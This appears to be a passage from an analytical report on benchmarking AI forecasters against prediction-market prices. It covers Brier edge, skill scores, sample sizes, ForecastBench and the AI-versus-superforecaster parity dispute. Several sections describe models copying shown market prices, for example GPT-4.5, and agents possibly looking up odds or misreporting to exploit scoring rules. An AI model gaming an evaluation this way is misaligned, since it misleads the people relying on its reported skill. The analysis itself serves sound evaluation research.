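Prophet Arena's results on 1,367 Kalshi events show that a forecaster can be better calibrated than the market price and still have a worse Brier score. Yang and colleagues measured calibration by the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.069 for the price and smaller for all five models they highlight. Only GPT-5, however, had a better Brier score than the price (0.184 against 0.187). Claude Sonnet 4 had the smallest gap of the five, 0.041, but a Brier score of 0.194. An absolute gap is not quite the calibration term in Murphy's formula, but the pattern suggests that the price had better resolution than most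 of the models.

Foresight Arena's leaderboard is simulated. Its rows are labelled with the names of real models, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov generated the forecasts with a random-number program, so the scores don't measure those models. They do show how splitting the edge into resolution and calibration works in practice, and where it fails. The simulated gemini-3-pro has an edge of 0.0034, made up of 0.0006 from resolution and 0.0028 from calibration. For the simulated gpt-5-2, the two parts are +0.0054 and −0.0044, which sum to 0.0010, but the actual edge is 0.0041.

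The mismatch probably arises because the calculation puts forecasts into ten bins. Forecasts of 51% and 59% go into the same bin, so the resolution term leaves out any skill in telling those events apart. With 350 forecasts in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show a calibration error of about 0.005 by chance, which is more than the edge of either simulated model. The split therefore needs far more than 350 questions to be reliable.

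### The baseline doesn't change the ranking

Suppose every forecaster answers the same *N* questions. Write *x*ᵢ for the outcome of question *i*, *b*ᵢ for the baseline and *p*ᵢ for a forecaster's probability. The forecaster's average edge is

(1/*N*) Σ (*b*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² − (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

The first sum doesn't depend on the forecaster, so it is the same number, *c*, for everyone. Each forecaster's edge is *c* minus its Brier score, so a lower Brier score always means a higher edge. The proof works for any *b*ᵢ, so using random numbers instead of market prices would produce the same ranking. The same argument works for the log score, although ranking by log edge can differ from ranking by Brier edge.

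The baseline does set the zero point, which can matter more than the ranking. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* compares 130 combinations of model and prompt from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. The best, a version of GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.100 on the market questions. The price scored 0.069, so all 130 had a negative edge. The ranking alone shows that GPT-4o came first, but not that it scored worse than the market price, which was already in its prompt. Alur and colleagues make the same point about a smaller set of ForecastBench questions, on which the best overall model from the original study scored 0.109 and the price about 0.096.

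### When forecasters answer different questions

The proof does not hold when forecasters answer different questions, because *c* then differs between forecasters. ForecastBench's superforecasters each answered only some of the questions. Among the 23 who answered at least 20 market questions, the correlation between the ranking by edge and the ranking by Brier score was only 0.36.

| Superforecaster | Brier score | Price's score on the same questions | Edge | Rank by Brier | Rank by edge | Rank after adjustment |
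|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F01 | 0.013 | 0.075 | +0.062 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| F03 | 0.030 | 0.069 | +0.039 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| F15 | 0.100 | 0.171 | +0.071 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| F17 | 0.102 | 0.167 | +0.065 | 17 | 2 | 4 |

F15 ranks fifteenth by Brier score but first by edge, because the market price was inaccurate on the questions F15 answered. Some of that rise in rank is a fair correction for harder questions. But a larger edge is also possible on a badly priced question, so F15 may have had more opportunity to gain one.

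The last column uses a statistical adjustment that estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question. Each question's effect depends on the scores of everyone who answered it. The price's score on a question is the same for all of them, so the question effect absorbs it completely. Here too, the adjusted ranking is the same whether it is computed from edges or from Brier scores.

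It does contribute when two groups of forecasters have no questions in common, such as a panel from 2024 and a model released in 2026, because shared answers can't then be used to estimate which set was harder. ForecastBench adjusts market questions for difficulty using the price's Brier score, so in this case it in effect ranks forecasters by edge. This assumes that prices were equally accurate in both periods. If errors in the newer prices add 0.005 more to the baseline's Brier score than errors in the older ones did, every newer forecaster that doesn't see the price gains 0.005 relative to the panel.

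Forecasters who can choose their questions can also raise their edge by answering only when the price looks wrong. Suppose the price is off by 20 percentage points on ten questions out of 100 and exactly right on the others. A model that knows the true chances has an expected edge of 0.04 per question if it answers only those ten, and 0.004 if it answers all 100. Scoring skipped questions as if the model had repeated the market price removes the advantage of skipping, because each skipped question then adds an edge of zero and the average is 0.004 either way.

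Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version of Foresight Arena might score only the questions on which a model clearly disagrees with the market. That would create an incentive to misreport. Suppose a question counts only if the forecast is more than 10 points from the price, and a model has averaged an edge of 0.04 so far. If the price is 0.60 and the model's actual estimate is 0.71, reporting that estimate has an expected edge of 0.0121, which would lower the average. Reporting 0.69 would avoid this by excluding the question.

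### Why the skill score behaves differently

The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the price's. On one shared set of questions, it ranks forecasters in the same order as the edge, but dividing by the price's score causes several problems that subtracting it, as in the edge, doesn't.

The ratio can reward dishonest forecasts. On a single question priced at 0.60, a forecaster who agrees that the chance is 60% gets a skill score of zero by reporting 0.60. Reporting 0.77 instead gives an expected skill score of +0.14, even though the forecaster has no information beyond the price. The price's Brier score is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Dividing by the smaller number gives the forecaster's errors more weight when the event happens, so shifting the forecast towards Yes raises the expected score.

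In a 1973 paper on skill scores, Murphy found that calculating the ratio separately for each forecast can encourage a lot of this hedging. Dividing the average scores for a whole collection of forecasts encourages much less, and the result is approximately proper once the collection has about 100 forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, explain that a skill score is fully proper if the reference score is a constant that doesn't depend on the outcomes, but a market price's score always depends on them.

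The ratio is also biased, because a lucky run for the price lowers the model's skill score more than an equally unlucky run raises it. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on each of two sets of questions, while the price scores 0.05 on one and 0.15 on the other. The edges are −0.05 and +0.05, which average to zero, but the skill scores are −1 and +0.33, which average to −0.33.

Wheatcroft shows this bias with forecasts of a quantity instead of a probability. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the expected skill score over *N* forecasts is −2/(*N* − 2) instead of zero, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.04 for fifty. He also simulated pairs of equally useful probability forecasters and found that the skill score was biased for both the Brier and log scores, while the plain difference in scores showed no apparent bias. The bias favours the reference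 forecast, so a small benchmark that reports skill scores will tend to understate how well models do relative to the market.

When the price's score is close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable. A model that trails the price by 0.01 has a skill score of −0.05 if the price scores 0.20, and −1 if the price scores 0.01. This partly explains TimeSeek's very low figures just before markets closed.

Averaging skill scores over several rounds can reverse a ranking. Suppose the market price has a Brier score of 0.05 in one round and 0.20 in the next, with the same number of questions in each. Model A scores 0.06 and 0.18, and Model B copies the price. A has the better average Brier score, 0.12 against 0.125, but its average skill score is −0.05 and B's is zero.

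Wheatcroft objects that a perfect skill score of 1 is usually out of reach, because it requires knowing the outcomes in advance. This weakens the ratio's appeal, which is that it appears to measure progress towards 1. If every event has a 70% chance and the price is always 0.60, a forecaster who knows the true chance exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against the market's 0.22. The forecaster's skill score in a large sample would be less than 0.05, though no honest forecaster could do better. Reporting the edge together with the price's Brier score avoids these problems, and a reader who wants the ratio can still calculate it.

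### Why a losing forecast can make money

A forecaster can have a negative edge and still make a profit. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true chance is 0.6, the price is 0.5, and two forecasters give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9. Each bets on whichever side it thinks is underpriced.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Brier edge | Bet | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
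| 0.45 | 0.2625 | −0.0125 | No | −10 cents |
| 0.90 | 0.3300 | −0.0800 | Yes | +10 cents |

The price has an expected Brier score of 0.25, so both forecasters would have scored better by repeating it. The forecaster who said 0.9 was much further from the truth but on the right side of the price, and the result of a fixed-size bet depends only on which side the forecast is on.

If a forecast's expected Brier edge over the market is positive on a single question, the true chance must be on the same side of the price as the forecast, so the bet makes money on average before trading costs. A positive expected edge is therefore a stricter test than a profitable bet.

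The second forecaster's profit also depends on keeping the bets small. A Kelly bettor who trusted the forecast of 0.9 would put 90% of their money on Yes and 10% on No, so a win would multiply the money by 1.8 and a loss would multiply it by 0.2. After six wins and four losses, only about 5% of the money would be left. This loss is reflected in the expected log edge of −0.29 nats per bet but not in the profit on one contract.

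Prophet Arena's simulated bets show that Brier score and betting return can be only loosely related. Each model bet a dollar on every market, and all of them lost money on average. GPT-5 had the best Brier score and got back 94 cents per dollar. GPT-4o got back 97 cents, although its Brier score of 0.198 was clearly worse than the market price's 0.187. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's return extends 10 cents either way, so luck could easily explain the 3-cent difference.

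## How many questions does it take to tell an edge from luck?

A model with no real edge can beat the market price for a while because single outcomes are unpredictable. The number of questions a benchmark needs depends on the size of the true edge and how much the measured edge varies between questions.

### The variance of the edge on one question

Let *X* be the outcome, 1 or 0. With a price of *b* and a forecast of *p*, the Brier edge on one question is

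(*b* − *X*)² − (*p* − *X*)² = *b*² − *p*² + 2(*p* − *b*)*X*

Only the last term is random. The variance of *X* is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true chance, so

variance of the edge = 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

For example, with a price of 0.60, a forecast of 0.70 and a true chance of 65%, the edge has a standard deviation of 0.095.

Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. In a one-sided 5% test, a model with no edge has a 5% chance of passing, and to pass it must have an average edge at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real edge, the true edge must be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The total is 2.487 standard errors, which gives

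*n* = 2.487² × 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)² / edge²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who derived both formulas for Foresight Arena, assume even odds and a typical gap of 15 points between forecast and market price. Under these assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 settled questions, an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392, and an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567. A two-sided test raises the number needed for an edge of 0.02 to 442.

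A smaller benchmark can still produce a significant result, but the result will exaggerate the edge. With 100 questions the standard error is 0.015, so the average edge must be at least about 0.025 to be significant. A model with a true edge of 0.02 would reach that threshold about 38% of the time, and each time its measured edge would be too high.

These figures assume the researcher subtracts the two scores question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Foresight Arena's simulation, the standard error was 0.0099 for the leading entry's Brier score and 0.0102 for the price's. If the two scores were unrelated, the standard error of the edge would be 0.0142. It was actually 0.0036, because the forecaster and the price score badly on the same surprises.

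### How realistic are the assumptions?

Events with even odds require the most questions. If every event had a 10% chance, detecting an edge of 0.02 would take 125 questions at the same 15-point gap. For a well-calibrated price, the average of *q*(1 − *q*) equals the price's Brier score. That score is about 0.077 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.25 for even odds.

Assuming a constant gap underestimates the number of questions required, because the variance depends on the average squared gap. A model that differs from the price by 5 points on half the questions and 25 on the rest has an average gap of 15 points, but testing it takes 44% more questions than if the gap were always 15.

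A standard deviation of 0.15 per question also seems high. The standard error in Foresight Arena's own simulation implies 0.067. Dominus calculated a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters' edge on 57 ForecastBench questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. At that standard deviation, detecting an edge of 0.02 would take about 65 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 would take about 260.

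But forecasters who stay close to the price also tend to have smaller edges. If a forecast equals the true chance, its expected edge is (*p* − *b*)². At even odds, a model that always forecasts the true chance has an edge of 0.0225 and needs 275 questions if it is 15 points from the price, but an edge of 0.0025 and about 2,470 questions if it is only 5 points away.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula implies that the standard error grows as forecasts differ more from the price, although they write that it shrinks. Forecasts that differ more are easier to test only because the edge from a correct disagreement grows faster than the standard error.

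Once results are in, the standard error is the standard deviation of the observed edges divided by √*n*, with no need to assume *q* or the gap. The formula still assumes that the questions are independent.

### Contracts that settle together

Many benchmark questions depend on the same event. In a set of 32 Polymarket markets, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) identifies six that depend on one event involving the US and Iran and twelve that depend on another involving the US and Venezuela.

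For two questions *i* and *j*, the covariance of the edges is

4(*p*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*p*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × covariance of the outcomes

Related outcomes matter most when the model's probabilities differ from the market's in the same direction. If a model gives one party a higher chance than the market does in ten states, a strong result for that party improves all ten edges. Rival candidates' outcomes are negatively related, but a model that puts one candidate above the market price usually puts another below it, so those edges also tend to move together.

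*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined traders with more than 100 trades who kept mainly to one side. They won 59.6% of their positions at prices that implied 51.0%. But they had mostly bought the winning side of a single election, so even thousands of their trades can't separate skill from luck.

Here is a small example with four monthly inflation reports and three contracts on each.

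| Report | Edge on each contract | Average |
|---|---|---|
| January | +0.08, +0.09, +0.10 | +0.09 |
| February | −0.03, −0.02, −0.01 | −0.02 |
| March | +0.06, +0.07, +0.08 | +0.07 |
| April | 0.00, +0.01, +0.02 | +0.01 |

The average edge is 0.0375. Treating the twelve contracts as independent gives a standard error of 0.0136, so the edge is 2.8 standard errors above zero and looks significant. Treating the four monthly averages as the observations instead gives a standard error of 0.0256, so the edge is only 1.5 standard errors above zero and is not significant.

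Miller gives a formula that also works when events have different numbers of contracts. It subtracts the overall average from every edge, adds up the results within each event, and squares each event's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by the number of contracts. The formula needs a fair number of events to be reliable. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times as large, so the test would need nine times as many questions for the same precision. On another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

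If each event has *m* contracts whose edges have a correlation of *r*, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five contracts per event and a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 348 to 1,044.

*Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses another method, the event bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws whole events at random, with all their contracts, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of those averages gives the confidence interval. Le resampled events to test whether large trades in Kalshi's political markets need a steeper recalibration slope than single-contract trades. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes ran from 0.29 to 0.75 when trades were treated as independent, and from 0.12 to 1.80 when events were resampled.

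Metaculus instead gives related questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so three thresholds for the same quantity count as 1.5 questions, and 64 questions about which team will win a tournament count as about six. Reweighting moved one bot from 13th place to 6th, partly because its bad results on three questions about geomagnetic storms counted for less. Metaculus chose the weights by judgement rather than estimating them, but they are usable when there are too few events to measure the correlation.

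Grouping by event still misses causes that different events share. A ceasefire, for example, can affect contracts on oil prices, inflation and an election. Researchers can regroup the questions by topic or by week to see whether the standard error grows.

### "Not significantly different" does not mean equal

When a benchmark is too small to detect an edge, its result is often reported as a tie. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* calls this a fundamental misinterpretation, because a real difference can also give a non-significant result when there is too little data.

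The Forecasting Research Institute's claim that AI has "likely reached parity" with superforecasters rests partly on p-values of 0.41, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14 for four submissions. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. None of the four differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the AI submissions are as accurate as the superforecasters.

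Data can't prove that an edge is exactly zero, but they can show that it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, which starts with a margin based on the smallest difference anyone would care about. If the margin is 0.01, one test must reject an edge of −0.01 or worse, and another an edge of +0.01 or better. With both tests at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.01 and +0.01.

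In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question. The 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to +2.37. The 90% interval, about −4.3 to +1.8, fits within a margin of 5 points but not within a margin of 3, so whether the two teams count as equivalent depends on the margin chosen. The bots had lost by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the result is good evidence of a much smaller gap, though not of equality.

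Showing equivalence takes more questions than detecting an edge of the same size. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true edge of zero, reaching 80% power takes about 480 questions for a margin of 0.02 and 1,930 for a margin of 0.01. Sample size was also a constraint in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 paper that measured accuracy on a law school admission test. It tested for equivalence within 2 percentage points on 1,037 questions, but not on a separate test with only 77.

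On ForecastBench, a margin of 0.01 would be too wide, because a model that repeats the shown price has an edge of about −0.008 and would count as equal to the market. A margin of 0.005 would exclude that model but require about 1,450 independent questions if the standard deviation is 0.065.

### Some entries will win by chance

If none of the 100 entries on a leaderboard had a real edge, about five would still pass a one-sided 5% test. Even small comparisons have this problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ.

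The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which reduced that rate to 4.2%. With hundreds of entries, however, the correction makes real edges very hard to detect. False-discovery control is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the entries declared better than the price, rather than trying to avoid any.

The standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. It accepts every entry up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose five of ten entries have p-values of 0.002, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.040, and the other five are above 0.2. Five pass without correction, four pass Benjamini–Hochberg, and one passes Bonferroni. Dominus applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 527 ForecastBench entries and found none that beat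 the price.

A related method estimates how many apparent winners are just lucky. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, give an example in which 75% of funds have just enough skill to cover their costs and 2% have more than that. In a two-sided test at the 10% level, 5% of the first group would look like winners by luck, which is 3.75% of all funds. About 5.6% of all funds would pass as winners, so about two-thirds of them would be lucky. When the researchers applied the method to 2,076 real funds, they classed only 0.6% as skilled.

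But a method that finds few winners may just lack the statistical power to detect more. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated noisy fund returns and found that the method classed 65% of funds with true excess returns of plus or minus 2% as having zero excess return. A small forecasting benchmark could miss real edges in the same way.

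Testing on new questions is a more direct way to check for luck. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) looked for Polymarket accounts with skill at predicting when events would happen. Of the accounts selected on the earlier half of the data, 22.5% still had statistically significant results on the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. This suggests some of the skill was real, although most of the selected accounts failed to repeat their result.

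Checking the same model again every night also gives it more chances to pass by luck. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) developed confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. They compared the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds had the better Brier score, but the difference was clear only after about 10,000 games.

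### Four agents at the 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches. About a day before each match, every agent searched the web and gave probabilities for each team winning and for a draw. They compared these 416 forecasts with bookmakers' odds after removing the bookmakers' margin.

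All four agents rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches. The Brier score here adds the squared errors on all three outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The log loss is the log score with its sign reversed. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
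| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 |

Overall, no agent had a better Brier score than the market, but Claude and Grok had slightly better log losses. Ding and colleagues write that the market led on Brier score in both stages, but in their figures Gemini beat it in the group stage (0.485 against 0.486) and the other three agents beat it in the knockout rounds.

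The tournament was far too small to settle such close comparisons. All four agents forecast the same 104 matches, so the sample for comparing an agent with the market is 104, not 416. With 104 yes-or-no questions at even odds and a 15-point gap, an edge must be at least about 0.037 to be detected reliably. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster led the price by 0.011 on 64 live markets, but with a sample that small, the edge would have to be at least about 0.047.

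The agents stayed closer to the market than that. Their probabilities for the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Suppose an agent typically moves 5 percentage points from one team to the other, and the true chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. The standard deviation of the three-outcome edge is then about 0.083 per match, so 104 matches are enough to detect an edge of about 0.020, which is larger than every gap in the Brier column. Confirming Claude's gap of 0.0017 would take nearly 15,000 matches. Even an agent whose 5-point disagreements were always exactly right would have an edge of only 0.005 and need about 1,700 matches, or 16 World Cups of this size.

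The agents' simulated betting returns varied more, from −18% for Claude to +10% for Grok. Ding and colleagues describe such differences as large and stable, but Claude lost $275 over 73 bets, and at its average stake and winning odds, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about $210.

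## Did the model copy the price or reach it independently?

The World Cup agents' probabilities correlated with the betting market's at 0.97 to 0.99. All four agents searched the web, where bookmakers' odds are easy to find, so they could have read the odds and adjusted them a little instead of working out similar probabilities on their own. Their scores would look the same either way. The difference matters for questions that no market covers, because a model that relies on copying would have no odds to use.

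ForecastBench offers some of the best evidence on copying, because its organisers show the price to some models but not to others, and publish the forecasts.

### How ForecastBench scores a market question

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from records such as share prices and protest counts. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

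The organisers build each question set ten days before forecasts are due and record the price of every market question that day (the shown price). *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves them little time to game the benchmark. The shown price is therefore about nine days old when a model first sees it. Entrants to the tournament leaderboard may use the shown price, search tools and any other help, while models on the baseline leaderboard get neither the price nor tools.

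ForecastBench's original rules encouraged copying. Market questions can take years to settle, and until a question settled, ForecastBench scored each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's latest price. A model could therefore score well by agreeing with the crowd even if the crowd was wrong. When a model gave no answer to a market question, the organisers filled in the market price on the due date, so that nobody would gain by looking up prices on the platforms' websites. As a result, a model that left every market question blank would, on average, have beaten one that repeated the older price it was shown. The organisers now fill in missing answers with 50%.

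The current method is based on the edge over the due-date price. The organisers subtract the edge from *C*, the average Brier score of that price over all settled market questions. The result is the adjusted Brier score, which they convert to the Brier Index that Kučinskas and colleagues introduced:

index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* − edge))

In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' edge of 0.0173 gave them an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters. Rankings by adjusted score correlated with the true ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

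A forecaster's index can change even when the forecaster's edge doesn't, because *C* changes as questions settle. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because *C* rose by 37%. Comparing a model's August index with the superforecasters' April index would therefore underrate the model.

### GPT-4.5 and the shown price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led all other models on ForecastBench's market questions, although OpenAI had released it in February and several newer models had joined since. Bastani and colleagues found that it was copying the market prices it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

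Copying the market price hid how fast models were improving. The best models' Brier scores improved by about 0.015 a year on market questions in the tournament, compared with 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard, where models had no price to copy.

A correlation of 0.994 isn't enough by itself to prove that the model copied the price. About half of ForecastBench's prices are close to 0 or 1, and high correlations are easier to reach when prices are widely spread. If the prices had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, and a forecaster who never saw them differed from them by random amounts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation would be about 0.994. If all the prices were near 50 cents, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the same differences would give a correlation of only 0.83.

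Correlation can also miss a real difference between a model's forecasts and market prices. If a model subtracts 10 points from every price, its forecasts still have a correlation of 1 with the prices.

Exact matches are better evidence of copying, but how strong they are depends on the price. Two people who think an event is almost impossible may both say 1% independently, but two people are much less likely to both say 37% unless one has seen the other's answer.

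Copying is by far the most likely explanation for GPT-4.5's forecasts because the model had little other information. ForecastBench's own runs gave it no access to news. To reach those forecasts independently, it would have had to come within half a point of the crowd on half the questions, using training data that was months out of date.

That argument doesn't work for outside entries, which can search the web and don't publish their prompts. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with the market price, nine of them above 0.99. An anonymous entry called red-lizard came within half a point of the price on 67% of questions. Some of those matches must be on near-certain events, where any sensible forecaster would agree with the market. Others could come from reading the same news as the traders, or from looking up the current price.

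### The score for adding nothing

*The Copier Line*, by Dominus, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. Repeating the price it was shown would give the forecaster an index of 70.93. Repeating the price on the due date would give 72.26, but the forecaster would have to look that price up.

| Forecast | Edge | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | +0.0220 | 76.6 |
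| Superforecaster median | +0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Shown price | −0.0076 | 70.9 |

*ForecastBench market questions, August 2026. Cassi is the system of a company called Cassi AI.*

Three-quarters of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no better than the shown price. Dominus's larger test of 527 entries found none that beat the price, and 442 did significantly worse after correction for the number of tests.

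The test compares each forecast with the due-date price, which is newer than the price shown. A perfect copy of the shown price could therefore count as significantly worse if it covered enough questions. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but some of them may have matched or slightly improved on it.

Only Cassi and the superforecaster median passed the test without correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that leaving out the correction is fair because others had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for ranking first on the same leaderboard. Dominus counts 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the price. If none had any edge and their results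 were independent, at least one would still reach a p-value of 0.004 about 30% of the time.

ForecastBench's own models provide more direct evidence of how much seeing the price helps, because the organisers run them on the same questions with and without it. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 such runs. Showing the price raised the index by a median of 15.66 points and helped in 29 of the 30 runs. Without the price, the median index was 51.5, barely above the 50 for answering 50% every time. With the price, it was 68.1, still below the 70.93 the models would have scored by repeating the price unchanged.

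Showing models the price also affects the overall ranking. In the July 2024 round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 without it, using otherwise similar prompts. It scored 0.138 on dataset questions in both cases, so its overall improvement came entirely from the market questions. Karger and colleagues report that all the top-performing models in that round had seen the price.

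The superforecasters also saw the market price for all 90 market questions in their survey, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was about right. Their edge therefore measures how well they improved on a price they had seen, as it does for a model that saw one.

### The parity dispute

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters and that Cassi had ranked above them on market questions, which no named system had done before. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. An earlier Cassi entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that it adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's. But a perfect copy of even the newer price scores 72.26, so a system with an index of 76.6 either improved on the price or was lucky.

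The Institute cautioned that it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Cassi leads on market questions by only 0.0047 in Brier score. Dominus's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so it is very weak evidence about which is better.

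Good Judgment disputed the claim later that month in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objected that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single survey in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it said that the superforecasters did not work in teams at all.

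Karger and colleagues describe the survey differently. It lasted nine days, and about halfway through, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. This was still less collaboration than Good Judgment normally arranges. The survey averaged eight forecasts per question, while the company says even its smallest projects usually have at least 16 forecasters.

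The complaint about old human scores is fair, but it doesn't show that the comparison favours AI. Dominus checked whether the market was unusually easy or hard to beat on the superforecasters' 57 settled questions. Adjusting for how close the prices were to 50% changed the superforecasters' edge over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

Good Judgment also argued that some market questions are really dataset questions. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment's most relevant objection here is that the Institute didn't discuss copying in its announcement, although it had reported GPT-4.5's copying nine months earlier.

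Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The newspaper took steps to keep later information from the AI. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did as well as the market but no better. Before the September 2025 decision, the AI listed Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from interest-rate futures, as starting points. In its explanation for the April 2026 decision, it reported relying heavily on market-based trackers.

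These explanations suggest that the AI matched the market partly by reading its prices. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, because a model can cite a source that barely affected its forecast. The test was also small. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions.

Good Judgment says the superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut while the market put the chance in the low 90s. They were right, but being certain instead of 92% sure improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. A certain forecast would also have received an infinitely bad log score if the Federal Reserve had left rates unchanged.

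The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. This would let superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which would address the objection that the human scores are old. It would provide little evidence about copying unless some forecasters answered without seeing the market price.

### Hiding the price

The simplest way to rule out copying is to leave the price out of the prompt. Lee and colleagues did this in TimeSeek and measured the correlation between the size of each model's errors and the size of the price's errors. It was between 0.19 and 0.41 for the ten models, while a perfect copy would have a correlation of 1. Some correlation is normal even between independent forecasters, because an unexpected outcome increases the errors of both.

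Leaving out the price is not enough if the model can search the web. Bastani and colleagues warned that capable models might look for market prices without being told to. A date filter doesn't prevent this, because a page showing yesterday's price predates today's forecast. Alur and colleagues therefore blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. The model could still find the price in news articles, and it might also reach FedWatch, which isn't a prediction market.

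In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) filtered the search results instead. Starting September 14, 2026, they used four commercial search services every two days to look for information on 150 open Polymarket and Kalshi questions. They saved every page returned and had models forecast from those pages once the outcomes were known. A filter removed the 6.5% of pages that showed the question's own market price. Each service typically returned around 40 pages at a time, so without the filter a model would have seen the price two or three times on average.

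With the price hidden, all the models did worse than the market. On each question's last forecast, the market scored 0.176 and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244. But on standard sports bets, such as who would win a match, the models came within 0.004 of the market. This may be because they are good at forecasting sport, or because match previews often quote bookmakers' odds, which a filter designed to catch the question's own price might miss. A strict test would remove any odds or market forecasts for the same event, whoever published them.

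### Comparing the same model with and without the price

Hiding the price shows how well a model does on its own, but not what it does with a price when it has one. For that, researchers need to run the same model on the same question twice, changing only whether the prompt includes the price. If *h* is the forecast with the price hidden, *s* the forecast with it shown and *b* the price, then the weight the model puts on the price is

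(*s* − *h*) / (*b* − *h*)

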